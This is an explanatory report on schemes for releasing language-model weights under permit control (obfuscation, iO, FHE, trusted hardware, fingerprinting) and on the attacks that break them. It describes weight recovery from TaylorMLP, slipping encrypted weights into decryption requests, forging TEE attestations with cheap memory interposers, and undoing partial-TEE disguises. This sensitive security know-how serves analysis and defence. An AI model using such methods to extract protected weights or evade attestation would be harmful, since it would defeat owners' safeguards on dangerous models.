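Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* that the weights can be calculated from the published numbers. Let u be the typical input plus the bias. For a neuron that cubes, the second published number is 3 × weight × u² and the third is 3 × weight × u, so dividing the second by the third gives u. If the two numbers are 54 and 18, u is 54/18 = 3. With a typical input of 2, the bias is then 1, and the weight is 18/(3 × 3) = 2. The activation functions in real models lead to harder equations, but a computer can solve them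 numerically, one neuron at a time.

Yang and colleagues tried the attack on six models and recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the disguised weights to within 1% of their original values. Rounding errors pushed the rest outside that range. On the largest, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, the attack recovered all 2.8 billion disguised weights in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Renting a similar machine would cost 22 cents.

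### What should a disguise guarantee?

TaylorMLP's designers had measured its accuracy and speed, but had not defined what an attacker must be unable to do. Yang and colleagues offer three definitions, each in the form of a game:

- In the weight-recovery game, the attacker sees the release and tries to work out the original weights.
- In the efficient-inference game, the attacker tries to get the same answers with less computation than the release needs.
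- In the indistinguishability game, the attacker sees two sets of weights trained on the same data, along with a release made from one of them, and has to say which one.

An attacker who recovers the original weights with little effort can win all three games, so TaylorMLP fails every definition. But resisting weight recovery is a low standard, because an attacker can copy a model's behavior without finding its exact weights. For instance, rounding the released weights to fewer digits might alone speed the model up.

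The indistinguishability game has the opposite problem, because any release that people can freely run will probably fail it. The attacker can give the same prompts to the release and both original models, then see which original's answers match the release's. This works because two models trained separately will disagree on some prompts, even if they were trained on the same data.

Yang and colleagues recommend that designers define their security goals, state which mathematical problems they assume to be hard, prove that breaking the scheme would require solving one of them, and then have people attack the finished software.

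### What indistinguishability obfuscation promises

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) avoids the trouble with the last game by comparing only programs that give the same output for every input. Take these two:

```
f(x) = (x + 1) + 2
g(x) = (x + 2) + 1
```

Programs f and g each use two additions to add 3 to their input. An iO obfuscator must rewrite them so that nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can tell which one a rewritten program came from.

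The obfuscator could do this by rewriting both programs as x + 3. Anyone could then see what the program does, but the guarantee would still hold, because iO only has to hide which version the programmer wrote. Nobody knows an efficient way to find such a standard form for every program. An efficient way would exist if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check was also easy to solve, but then permits would be easy to forge too.

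An owner would prefer ideal obfuscation, in which reading the program reveals nothing more than sending it inputs and seeing its outputs. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that no method can do this for every program. Their proof uses a peculiar kind of program. For example, suppose a program returns 917 when given the number 582. When given another program, it runs that program on 582 and reveals the owner's secret if the result is 917. Someone who can only send inputs would have to guess 582 or 917. But someone with a copy can feed the program to itself, however well the owner has disguised it, and read the secret.

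A language model doesn't contain a trap like this, so the proof doesn't rule out hiding a model's workings. But it does mean an owner can't rely on a general method that hides everything about every program.

### Does iO protect a model that checks permits?

Theorem 2 of Cheng and colleagues states that if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists for the model and nobody can forge the owner's signatures, then a scheme exists that resists both forgery and extraction. The owner writes a program C that takes a prompt and a permit. If the permit's signature is valid, C runs the model; otherwise it returns noise. The owner then obfuscates C and publishes the result.

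Obfuscation doesn't change what C does, so an attacker who gets a good answer to a new prompt must have forged a valid signature on its hash. This argument holds as long as the noise is never close to the right answer and nobody can find two prompts with the same hash.

The argument about extraction is weaker because it assumes what it has to prove. Cheng and colleagues imagine a second program, C₁, that does the same thing as C but has the check thoroughly mixed into the model. Nobody can tell the obfuscated C from the obfuscated C₁, so any method of removing the check from one would also work on the other. They call this a contradiction because they assume nobody can separate the check from the model in C₁. But iO hasn't failed if an attacker can remove the check from both programs.

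The argument does establish that iO is at least as good as any other disguise that produces a program of the same size. Suppose some cleverly written C₁ really did protect the model. Anyone who had C₁ could obfuscate it, and the result would look just like the obfuscated C, so an attack on the obfuscated C would also defeat C₁. An owner could therefore obfuscate C without having to invent C₁, but the argument doesn't show that such a C₁ exists.

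A more convincing proof would replace C with Z, a program of the same size that always returns noise and so contains nothing to steal. If nobody could tell the obfuscated C from the obfuscated Z, the download would be useless to anyone without permits.

Unfortunately, C and Z don't do the same thing. In the toy RSA scheme, a prompt with a hash of 4 has one valid permit, 16. Given that prompt and 16, C returns the model's answer and Z returns noise. With 600-digit numbers, nobody could find the valid permit without the signing key, but it still exists, so the programs still differ. iO guarantees nothing about programs that differ on even one input.

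Differing-inputs obfuscation closes this gap. It guarantees that two programs look alike once obfuscated if nobody can feasibly find an input on which they differ. Finding such an input for C and Z requires forging a permit, so the guarantee applies.

The same reasoning can cover an attacker who has bought some permits. Z becomes a program that contains only the answers to the prompts those permits cover and returns noise for everything else. This program differs from C only on inputs with permits the attacker doesn't have, so the attacker would learn nothing from the download beyond the purchased answers. The argument is simplest if the attacker chooses all the prompts before seeing the download, which a real attacker wouldn't do. The attacker could also still distil the purchased answers.

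But differing-inputs obfuscation is a much stronger assumption than iO. Cryptographers have theoretical reasons to doubt that it can exist for all programs when the attacker has certain kinds of extra information. Plain iO already gives the same guarantee for pairs of programs that differ on only a few inputs, but C and Z differ on too many, at least one for every possible prompt.

Plain iO might still be enough with a permit system designed for the purpose. The proof would turn C into Z one prompt at a time. At each step, it would replace the public data used to check permits with data that looks the same but makes every permit for that prompt invalid. The two programs would then agree on every input for that prompt, and iO would let the proof swap the model's answer for noise. An ordinary signature scheme such as RSA doesn't allow this replacement, because every hash has a valid signature.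 The proof would also need a step for every possible prompt, and the tiny chance of failure at each step would add up.

### Programs that run once, or only after payment

Witness encryption has the same problem. It locks a message with a puzzle instead of a key, and anyone with a solution can unlock it. The puzzle could be to produce the owner's signature on a particular hash, so a permit would unlock the answer to one prompt.

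Basic witness encryption guarantees secrecy only if the puzzle has no solution. A valid signature always exists, so the guarantee does not apply to permits. The owner needs extractable witness encryption, which guarantees that anyone who can read the message knows a solution. Stambler (2025) notes that nobody knows how to build this from standard assumptions, and that versions based on tools such as iO are highly inefficient.

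Extractable witness encryption could stop people from running a program again, which permits alone can't do. A one-time program works for a single input of the user's choice. Ordinary software can't enforce this limit because the user can restore an earlier copy, but a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers, can hold a record that the user doesn't control. In a proof-of-stake blockchain, participants called validators put down a deposit and sign each new block of records.

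Stambler credits Goyal and Goyal with showing how to combine the two. The user would record the chosen input on the ledger, and the program would run only on an input that the validators' signatures confirm. Restoring an old copy of the program wouldn't erase the record. A pay-to-use program works similarly but checks for a payment.

In such a scheme, the validators' signatures would replace the owner's permit. The owner could set a price once and take no part in individual queries. That suits an owner who wants payment, but nobody would judge whether a query is dangerous. The owner would also have to trust that most validators won't secretly sign a false version of the ledger.

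Stambler proposes a way to build one-time and pay-to-use programs without extractable witness encryption. It uses simpler kinds of witness encryption that depend on signatures and the contents of the next block. This is a theoretical advance, but Stambler calls it impractical. Validators would have to sign a summary of the ledger bit by bit, and the method of storing their keys is inefficient.

### Could anyone obfuscate a language model?

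Even if iO were strong enough in theory, it would be hard to use on a language model. Cheng and colleagues report severe problems with its speed and scale. They use it only to argue that a secure scheme is possible, and don't recommend building one this way.

Long prompts are a particular problem. According to Jain and Jin, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence*, the security proofs for all known general-purpose obfuscation methods get exponentially weaker as the program's input gets longer, with each extra bit roughly doubling the loss.

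Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens takes 17 bits per token, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens is 17,000 bits long. The proof then loses a factor of about 2¹⁷⁰⁰⁰, which the owner has to make up for with larger keys. If breaking the underlying problem with a key of λ bits takes 2^√λ steps, √λ has to exceed 17,000 to outweigh the loss. The key then needs more than 289 million bits, compared with a few hundred or a few thousand for common encryption keys.

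This weakness is in the proofs and may not be exploitable. An owner could use smaller keys and hope they are secure, but would give up iO's main advantage over TaylorMLP, its proof. Jain and Jin's approach wouldn't directly help with C and Z, because it relies on mathematical proofs that two programs are equivalent, and C and Z aren't.

### Running a model without being able to read it

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. In a permit scheme based on FHE, users run a model whose weights they can't read, get an encrypted answer, and ask the owner to decrypt it.

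The toy RSA numbers can show the principle. Encrypting a number means cubing it, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. A weight of 2 becomes 8, and an input of 4 becomes 31. A user who has only the encrypted numbers multiplies them to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. The owner decrypts this by raising 17 to the secret exponent, 7, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 8, which is 2 × 4, so the user has multiplied the input by the weight without seeing the weight.

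This toy version isn't secure, because the user could encrypt 1, 2, 3 and so on until one matched the encrypted weight. It also allows only multiplication. FHE schemes allow addition too, and mix random noise into each encrypted number so that two encryptions of the same number differ.

Cheng and colleagues describe the design as follows:

1. The owner generates a public key, which encrypts, and a secret key, which decrypts.
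2. The owner rewrites the model using only additions and multiplications. Other functions have to be approximated, and some FHE schemes also require whole numbers, so the model may lose accuracy.
3. The owner encrypts the weights and publishes them with the public key.
4. The user encrypts a prompt with the public key and runs the model on it.
5. The user sends the encrypted answer to the owner with a permit. If the permit is valid, the owner decrypts the answer and sends it back.

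The owner checks the permit on a separate computer, so the download contains no check to delete. A user who skips this step has only encrypted numbers. The design still reveals the model's architecture, because the user needs to know which operations to perform.

Cheng and colleagues estimate that FHE often multiplies the computation by between 1,000 and 100,000, which they say makes it infeasible for a full-size language model. An answer that normally takes 10 seconds and costs one cent would take about three hours to eleven days on the same hardware and cost $10 to $1,000. Much of the extra computation comes from handling the noise, which grows with every operation until the computer has to reduce it with a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

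Other cryptographic methods are slow too. Yang and colleagues mention PUMA, a 2023 system that divides the work among several computers so that none of them has access to the weights or the prompt. It took about five minutes to produce one token with a Llama model of seven billion weights. At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about three and a half days.

Language models also generate one token at a time, and under FHE the user can't read any of them. If the owner decrypts each token, a 1,000-token answer requires 1,000 exchanges. If the user keeps everything encrypted, the computer can't detect when the answer is finished, so it has to continue to the maximum length every time.

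Encrypting only part of the model with fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) reduces the slowdown. If the encrypted part normally accounts for 1% of the computation and FHE makes it 1,000 times slower, the whole model takes about 11 times as long. At 100,000 times slower, it takes about 1,000 times as long. Cheng and colleagues propose encrypting part of the model this way and using ordinary obfuscation for the rest. They argue that an attacker would have to buy enough answers to train a replacement for the encrypted part. The owner can make this more expensive by encrypting more of the model or charging more for answers.

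But the smaller the encrypted part, the easier it probably is to replace. Yan restored a locked digit classifier by training one new layer on 50 images. If the encrypted part is in the middle of the model, the owner has to decrypt its output before the user can run the rest of the model, and the user can collect those outputs as training data.

### What does the owner see?

In the basic permit scheme, the owner sees only a hash of the prompt. With FHE, the owner decrypts every answer and can read it, and an answer usually reveals a good deal about the prompt.

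The owner may also see the prompt. The steps above let users encrypt their own prompts, but in an appendix Cheng and colleagues describe a version in which both keys are private. Users then have to send the owner their prompt in plain text and get back the encrypted version, which serves as the permit. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this exposes users' data and suggest that the owner encrypt the prompts inside a secure chip.

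A hospital that chose this design to protect its patients' records would reveal as much to the owner as it would by using an API. It would also do thousands of times more computation, on its own machines, and would still lose access whenever the owner's server was down.

Users could hide their answers from the owner by masking them, which means adding a random number to the encrypted answer before sending it. If the answer is token number 8 and the random number is 50,000, the owner decrypts the sum, 50,008, and sends it back, and the user subtracts 50,000 to get 8. The owner learns nothing about the answer if the random number can be anything in the range that the scheme uses and sums wrap around at the end of that range.

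However, an owner who can't read the answers also can't tell whether a user has sent an answer or something else. The weights in the download are encrypted under the same key, so a user could get a permit for a cake recipe and send in an encrypted weight instead of the encrypted answer. In the toy example, the user sends 8 and the owner sends back 2. Real FHE schemes can pack thousands of numbers into one encrypted message, so each permit might let a user decrypt thousands of weights.

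Reading the answers wouldn't reliably prevent this. Because a user can compute with encrypted numbers, they could turn the binary digits of a weight into harmless-looking words, with "flour" for 0 and "sugar" for 1. The standard security guarantee for FHE doesn't cover this, because it assumes attackers never get to choose a message and see it decrypted. With some schemes, enough chosen decryptions can reveal the secret key.

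The owner therefore needs proof that each encrypted answer came from running the right model on the approved prompt. Cheng and colleagues list a "usage proof" as optional, but the design isn't secure without one or something similar. Proving billions of encrypted operations would add more computation to a design that already requires too much.

Functional encryption would avoid the second exchange with the owner. The owner encrypts an approved prompt, and the user's copy of the program turns it directly into a readable answer and reveals nothing else. The user would have no encrypted answers to send back, and so couldn't slip a weight in among them. But the owner would see every prompt. Cheng and colleagues also say that functional encryption works for only a very small set of functions and doesn't scale.

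### Did the discoveries of 2026 weaken the foundations?

Proofs about iO and FHE assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. One of the most important is learning with errors (LWE), the problem of finding secret numbers from a set of slightly wrong equations.

In the earlier example of an attacker who watches a layer run, exact results of 8 and 9 revealed the secret weights 2 and 3. If small errors change the 8 to 9 and the 9 to 8, the same equations give 1.4 and 3.8. Real LWE uses hundreds of secret numbers, and its results are remainders after division, which makes the errors much harder to correct for.

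*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) constructs iO from four assumptions, including LWE and one about bilinear groups, which cryptographers build from elliptic curves. All four underlying problems must be "subexponentially" hard, which roughly means that solving one with a key of λ bits takes at least 2^(λ^ε) steps, for some fixed ε above zero. With ε = ½, the exponent is √λ, as in the calculation about long prompts.

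In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that every method of solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where c is a fixed number above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

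The improvement is small. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the new exponent as roughly n × log log n / √(log n), times an unspecified constant. For a million variables, with base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant, the exponent falls from 1,000,000 to about 967,000. An exponent of √n would be 1,000. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new method will never beat the software people already use for such problems.

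Fortnow also explains that getting subexponential methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check would require the exponent for 3-SAT to grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. OpenAI's result doesn't come close to this. Methods that fast would presumably break the assumptions behind the 2020 construction of iO, since a secret key is a solution that is easy to check, but the October result alone doesn't break them.

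The refutation has had some effect on cryptography, though. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, mentions new attacks on "structured lattices" that use the refutation and run in slightly less than exponential time on ordinary computers. The statement doesn't discuss iO.

LWE is based on lattices, which are geometric grids. Plain LWE needs a large table of random numbers, but versions that use structured lattices generate whole blocks of the table from a single row, as *Beyond LWE* (2026) explains. If the first row is 5, 2, 7, 1, the next might be −1, 5, 2, 7, where each number moves one place to the right and the last returns to the front with its sign changed. This makes the keys much smaller but gives attackers a pattern to exploit.

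On November 30, Anthropic published a method by which a quantum computer could exploit it. Aaronson (2026) concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* that two structured versions of LWE, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, should no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, while plain LWE apparently remains unbroken. The attack is far from practical. CIRG estimates that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer, even against the smallest keys in two current standards.

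The 2020 construction of iO uses plain LWE, so this attack doesn't apply to it directly. Anthropic said that its other results increased its confidence in unstructured lattices, and CIRG agrees that those results are meaningful evidence in the lattices' favour. But a large quantum computer would still break the construction, because it also relies on bilinear groups, which are vulnerable to such a computer, like other systems based on elliptic curves.

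More news about elliptic curves may also be coming. According to thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, unpublished advances at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted official warnings on December 2 to move to post-quantum cryptography. The next day, Google and Mozilla announced that they would stop using P-256, a common elliptic curve. This is a reason for caution about the curves that iO needs, though it isn't evidence of an attack on them.

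FHE is more exposed to the lattice results because its practical versions generally rely on structured lattices to reduce size and computation. Switching to plain LWE would make encrypted models even larger and slower. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, called for new mathematical foundations for computing on encrypted data, at least as a backup.

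CIRG advises organisations to build systems in which they can quickly replace one encryption scheme with another. The owner of a published model can't do this, because people will keep the copies they have already downloaded, so the original encryption has to hold for as long as the weights are worth stealing. For a commercial model that may be only a year or two, since better ones will replace it, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon will still be dangerous in twenty years.

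## Can the hardware that runs the model enforce the check?

FHE keeps the weights encrypted even while the model runs, but makes the model thousands of times slower. A trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a protected part of the processor, can instead decrypt the weights and run the model at nearly full speed while hiding them from the machine's owner. Even an administrator who controls the operating system should be unable to read or change what is inside the TEE.

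### From encrypted file to answer

Cheng and colleagues outline a permit scheme that uses TEEs. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The model's owner writes a program that checks permits and runs the model. The owner then encrypts the weights and publishes everything except the decryption key.
2. The user starts the program in a TEE on their own machine, and the chip hashes it.
3. The chip signs the hash, along with a public key that the program has just generated. This signed statement is called an attestation, and a certificate from the manufacturer shows that a genuine chip made it.
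4. The owner compares the hash with that of the approved program. If they match, the owner encrypts the decryption key with the program's public key and sends it back, so that only that program can read it.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE.
6. For each query, the user gets a permit from the owner and gives it to the program with the prompt. The program verifies the permit and only then computes the answer.

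The file alone is useless because its weights are encrypted and it doesn't contain the decryption key. A user can delete the check or replace the verification key, but this changes the program's hash, so the owner won't send the decryption key. The user also can't save the decrypted weights after one approved query, because they exist only in protected memory.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the program could also limit the number of queries. Restarting the program would reset its count but also erase the decryption key, which the program would then have to request again. The owner could therefore allow, say, 1,000 queries each time the program requests the key.

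### What do users give up?

Users can run the model but can't read its weights, so outside researchers can't study how it works. Users can fine-tune it only if the approved program includes that function. The model runs only on chips that the owner accepts, and the machine needs the owner's server every time it restarts. If the owner goes out of business, the file becomes unusable at the next restart.

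The effect on privacy is less clear. Cheng and colleagues list privacy as an advantage of TEEs in one table and mark it as missing in another. The owner needs only a hash of the prompt to issue a permit, but the user may be unable to inspect the program that reads the prompt. A cautious hospital could disconnect the machine from the network once it has the key, then pass hashes and permits through another computer.

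### Do fast enough chips exist?

Cheng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that TEEs couldn't yet protect models with billions of weights because suitable graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, weren't commercially available. They noted in an appendix that cloud companies were working with Nvidia to offer them. Such GPUs are now on sale. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* cover several of its server chips, including the H100, H200 and B200.

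The GPU can't provide the protection by itself. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the GPU has to work with a TEE in the computer's main processor, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The two chips encrypt the data passing between them.

The slowdown from confidential computing depends on the chip, the software and the workload. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a 4–8% loss of throughput on the H100, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 11.5–20.2% for models with 7 billion and 30 billion weights.

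The newer B200 can lose less performance. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) reduced the loss to 1–3%, although it was 30–40% with standard software. A 3% loss would meet the 5% overhead limit in the earlier fraud-detection example. For training on eight GPUs, the loss was 10–13%.

Protection hardly slows the calculations, because the GPU works on decrypted numbers. Most of the delay comes from communication. Each time the main processor gives the GPU a task, encryption adds about 12 millionths of a second. Asad and Grunseid's test program sent about 181 tasks for each step of generating text, and protection made it take 2.41 times as long. When they recorded the tasks once and sent them as a single bundle, the program took only 1.04 times as long as it did without protection. Links between GPUs add further delay, so a model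 with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and 3% on eight.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so independent tests of their settings would be useful. They measured only speed and did not test whether the protection holds.

These speeds also depend on the weights staying loaded. In the outline by Cheng and colleagues, the program decrypts the weights after each valid permit and encrypts them again before it exits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the encrypted link to one B200 carries about 10 gigabytes per second, so reloading the model every time would add about 14 seconds to each query. A practical version would leave the decrypted weights in protected memory between queries.

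Hardware support for confidential computing is still patchy. Google's own AI chips don't yet offer it, according to Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* describes mature GPU support as largely limited to recent Nvidia server chips. A hospital with such a server could run a protected model, but someone with a laptop or phone probably couldn't.

### Protecting only part of the model

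Many ordinary processors have trusted execution environments (TEEs), but these are too slow for a large language model and often have too little protected memory. Some designs therefore keep only the small calculations in the TEE and send the large multiplications to an ordinary GPU, where the user can see everything the GPU processes. The TEE disguises the weights before sending them and corrects the results afterwards.

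The correction has to take little computation, so practical schemes disguise the weights with a simpler pattern than an independent random number for each one. Independent random numbers would hide the weights well, but Zhou and colleagues point out that removing their effect would take the TEE as much work as the original multiplication, leaving no reason to use the GPU.

A 2025 scheme called ArrowCloak, for example, rescales each column of weights, adds a multiple of one secret list and then shuffles the columns. Suppose a column is (2, 5, 1) and the secret list is (1, 0, 3). Doubling the column and adding four times the list gives (8, 10, 14), which no longer resembles the original. For an input of (1, 1, 1), the GPU returns 32. The TEE calculates that the secret list alone would give 4, subtracts four times that from 32 to get 16, and halves the result to get 8, as the original column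 would give. The TEE does the secret-list calculation only once per input, however many columns there are.

The attack in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* exploits this shared list. Because the disguise pushes every column in the same direction, an attacker who analyses the columns together can find that direction and ignore it. Columns in real models contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, so ignoring one direction leaves most of the information. The attacker can then match the columns with those of the public model that the owner fine-tuned. Classifiers rebuilt this way agreed with the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs.

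The ArrowCloak paper had argued that breaking its scheme meant solving learning with errors (LWE), but the argument was backwards. The paper rewrote weight recovery to look like an LWE problem, when it needed to prove that anyone who could recover the weights could also solve LWE.

Using more secret lists makes the attack less effective. With 64 lists, a rebuilt text classifier agreed with the original on 95.5% of inputs. With 512, it agreed on 48%, no better than guessing between two categories, although the attack still recovered almost the entire column order. But this model's square weight tables are only 768 numbers wide, so correcting for 512 lists takes about a third more multiplications than running such a table inside the TEE.

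Zhou and colleagues found that the weakness extends well beyond ArrowCloak. All seven published schemes they examined disguise weights with some mix of four operations: changing a few scattered numbers, adding multiples of a few secret lists, reordering columns, and rescaling columns. Their attack produced close copies even when a scheme combined all four.

Some schemes change the disguise every few rounds so that attackers can't learn it. This can backfire because each change gives the attacker another view of the same weights. With four views, Zhou and colleagues could work out the secret lists and subtract them without using the public model. They needed that model only for the last stage, which also required fine-tuning on at most 1% as much data as the original training set. The attack would therefore be harder against a model trained from scratch, but part of it would still work.

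Zhou and colleagues propose two further operations that mix rows and columns together. These reduced the copies' average accuracy to about what an attacker could get from black-box access. However, the tests used models with at most 1.5 billion weights and an attack that wasn't designed for these operations.

Some systems hide the inputs too. ShadowNet, one of the systems compared in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026), adds a random number to each input value. Suppose the input is 4, the random number is 10 and the weight is 3. The GPU multiplies 14 by 3 to get 42. The TEE has already calculated 10 times 3, so it subtracts 30 from 42 to get 12. The TEE should use each random number only once. If it used 10 again and the GPU received 15, an attacker would know that the second input was 1 larger than the first.

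Cheng and colleagues suggest that a TEE could also replace FHE in their plan to hide a few layers and obfuscate the rest. This would be much faster, but an attacker could still try to train replacements for the hidden layers. Cheng and colleagues support the plan with a cost formula rather than an experiment.

### What does the owner have to trust?

Even if the whole model stays inside protected hardware, the scheme depends on several assumptions:

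- **The manufacturer's keys stay secret.** Nvidia burns a unique key into each GPU when it makes the chip. Anyone who obtained the keys behind its certificates could make a fake chip look genuine.
- **The firmware is correct.** Firmware is the built-in software that controls a chip. Most of Nvidia's code for this feature is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to work out much of the design from patents and intercepted messages. A flaw in the main processor's TEE also exposes the GPU, and researchers have found a number of flaws in both Intel's and AMD's.
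- **Nothing useful leaks through timing, power use or radio emissions.** Nvidia switches off precise timers in protected mode for this reason. *Kraken* (2026) uses electromagnetic signals from GPUs to extract the weights of neural networks, though its work on language models is only exploratory.
- **A patient attacker who owns the machine can't get inside the chip.** The GPU has to keep the weights unencrypted in its own memory while it uses them. Gu and colleagues explain that Nvidia's protection doesn't cover attackers who open the package and probe that memory. They say this is difficult and likely to destroy the chip, but a well-funded thief could afford to destroy a few.

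Some attacks cause errors in a chip instead of reading data from it. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes one that used memory errors in a consumer GPU to take control of the whole computer. This matters less for a permit scheme, whose users already control their computers. Similar errors would matter more if they could change a protected program after the chip had attested to it.

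### Physical attacks since 2025

Server TEEs are designed mainly for data centres, where their security depends on the operator keeping intruders away from the machines. In a permit scheme, though, the operator is the person most likely to steal the weights.

Three attacks published in 2025, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, showed how much physical access matters. In each, researchers placed a small device between the processor and its memory. The first two worked only with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail also works with the type in current servers. Researchers had previously put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device built from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. The team also published the plans for it, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

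All three attacks exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. Encrypting the same data at the same place in memory always gives the same result, so someone who watches the memory traffic can recognise repeated values without the encryption key. Chuang and colleagues used such patterns to recover the secret attestation key of a fully updated Intel processor that Intel's own checks rated as trustworthy.

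With that key, an attacker can sign an attestation for any program. Chuang and colleagues also found they could present a genuine attestation from another computer's GPU as their own. They then ran unprotected AI software that passed Nvidia's checks.

This would defeat a permit scheme without breaking the encryption on the weights. The attacker could run an ordinary program, falsely attest that it was the approved one, and ask the owner for the decryption key. The owner could not distinguish this request from an honest customer's.

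The manufacturers' replies give a model's owner little reassurance. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that such attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD gives the same reason for not planning a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Nvidia replied that physical security, together with protections such as Intel's, reduces the risk. But Goodin's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) points out that Nvidia had also claimed its technology protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

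Intel once used stronger encryption, which gives a different result each time it encrypts the same data. Intel first put that version of its TEE in personal computers, partly to stop users from copying high-definition films, a problem much like protecting weights. But that version covered only a few hundred megabytes of memory, while servers may need to encrypt terabytes. Intel told Goodin that full protection would add significantly to the cost. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also said that a software update can't change the encryption in processors already sold.

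Programs can partly defend themselves by storing a changing counter next to each piece of data, so that the encrypted values don't repeat. The version Goodin describes uses half of each block for the counter, which doubles the memory the data needs. A program might do this for its most important keys, but that wouldn't protect the processor's separate attestation key.

Another defence is to check where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain services now accept only processors in secure data centres, or processors they have individually approved. A model's owner could do the same. That might suit a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company, but it would rule out most people who want to run the model on their own machines.

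### Why one theft is enough

Every protected copy decrypts to the same weights. The owner could encrypt each customer's download with a different key, but a thief who got the weights out of one chip would still have the whole model. They could post it online, and anyone could run it on ordinary hardware without a permit. The owner could block that chip and stop sending keys to others of its type, but couldn't recall the stolen weights.

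TEE.fail provides a close parallel. Secret Network, a blockchain service for private transactions, gave all its validators the same master key and relied on TEEs to hide it. Chuang and colleagues showed that attacking one validator's machine was enough to get the key and read the whole network's confidential data. (They tested this on a separate copy of the system.)

The risk therefore grows with the number of customers. Suppose each customer has a one in 10,000 chance of extracting the weights in a given year, independently of the others. With 100 customers, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. With 10,000 customers, it is about 63%. In practice, the chances wouldn't be independent, because once someone publishes a cheap method, every dishonest customer can try it.

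### Could GPUs check every model?

Encryption protects only models whose owners choose to use it. In 2026 one author proposed a broader measure: GPUs would refuse to load a model that lacks a safety certificate. The author compares this to the certificates websites use to show that they encrypt visitors' data. The check would go into CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, and might apply only to the most capable models.

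The certificate would cover the model and not each prompt, so anyone could use a certified model for any purpose. The author acknowledges that nobody knows how to certify that a model is safe. GPUs could instead accept only the developer's original weights and reject fine-tuned versions. This would stop people from training away a model's refusals, but it would also stop harmless fine-tuning. It would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

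Chip makers would also need a way to recognise a model, because a GPU multiplies weights much like it multiplies the numbers in a weather forecast or a video game. A list of banned models would be easy to evade, because reordering the neurons within a layer changes the file's hash but not the model's answers. A list of approved models would work only if the GPU could detect that an unlisted program was running a language model. Otherwise, every program that multiplies large tables of numbers would need approval, including those that train new models.

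If the check were in ordinary software, users could remove it, so Nvidia would have to build it into the chip or its signed firmware. Its newer GPUs already verify Nvidia's signature on some of their firmware before running it, so part of what is needed exists. But verifying a few files that Nvidia wrote itself is much easier than checking everything its customers run. Nvidia would also need a reason to sell chips that do less than its competitors', and the author doesn't say what that reason might be. Unless every other maker of AI chips added the same check, users could switch to chips without it.

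GPUs already sold would be even harder to control, because their owners could decline any CUDA update that added the check. The author expects the most powerful future models to run efficiently only on newer GPUs, which need newer software, but concedes that large groups of older GPUs could run them at greater expense.

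## Can detection and penalties replace a technical lock?

The designs described so far are meant to stop people from using a model without permission. OML 1.0, which Cheng and colleagues call "deployable today", is meant to catch businesses that don't pay, without blocking anyone's use.

### How OML 1.0 works

OML 1.0 is meant for hosts, which are businesses that run a model for customers of their own. It relies on fingerprints, the secret questions and answers trained into the model. For example, the question might be the opening of a paragraph about gardening and the answer "submarine", which another model would be very unlikely to give. The scheme works as follows:

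1. The host signs a licence, puts down a deposit and downloads a fingerprinted copy of the model.
2. Whenever a customer sends a query, the host must get a permit from a platform that keeps records for the owner. The copy works just as well without one, so a dishonest host can skip this step.
3. Testers pose as ordinary customers and send the host fingerprint questions.
4. If the host returns the secret answer and the platform has no record of the query, the host loses its deposit.

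The permit here is more like a receipt, which an honest host can use to answer a false accusation, and it doesn't unlock anything. Testers might be dishonest too, so the platform gives them the questions without the answers. A tester who wants to frame a host would have to guess the answer. Each tester also gets different questions, so if one sells theirs to a host, the other testers' questions stay secret.

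*Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) calls this "semi-open" access and leaves fully open access to a planned OML 2.0.
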